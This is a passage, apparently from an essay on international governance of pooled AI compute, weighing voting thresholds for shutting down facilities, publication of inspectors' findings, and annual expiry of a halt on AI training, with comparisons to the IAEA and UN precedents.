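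One design for pooled compute reduces this problem by making it easier to stop work than to start it. About 30% of the members could shut down the facilities, so in a council of fifteen, five votes would be enough. Five governments could also use that power to harass a rival, so a shutdown should be short unless a majority votes to extend it.

Publishing findings would make a veto more embarrassing and a biased inspectorate easier to expose. If every member knew that inspectors had found a forbidden run, governments could impose their own sanctions without the council's permission. The body could keep technical details secret but publish its conclusion, its confidence and the record of votes. Even then, great powers could still dominate how the findings are used. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that the IAEA's legitimacy suffers when this happens.

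Expiry dates keep emergency powers from becoming permanent, but they also determine whether a veto can end a power or prolong it. The Syrian inquiry needed renewal, so Russia could end it by vetoing the renewal. The UN's sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s had no end date, so the United States and Britain could keep them in place against the wishes of other members. If a halt on AI training lapsed every year unless two-thirds of the members renewed it, no single country could end or prolong it alone. However, companies that wanted to resume training could lobby members before each year's vote.
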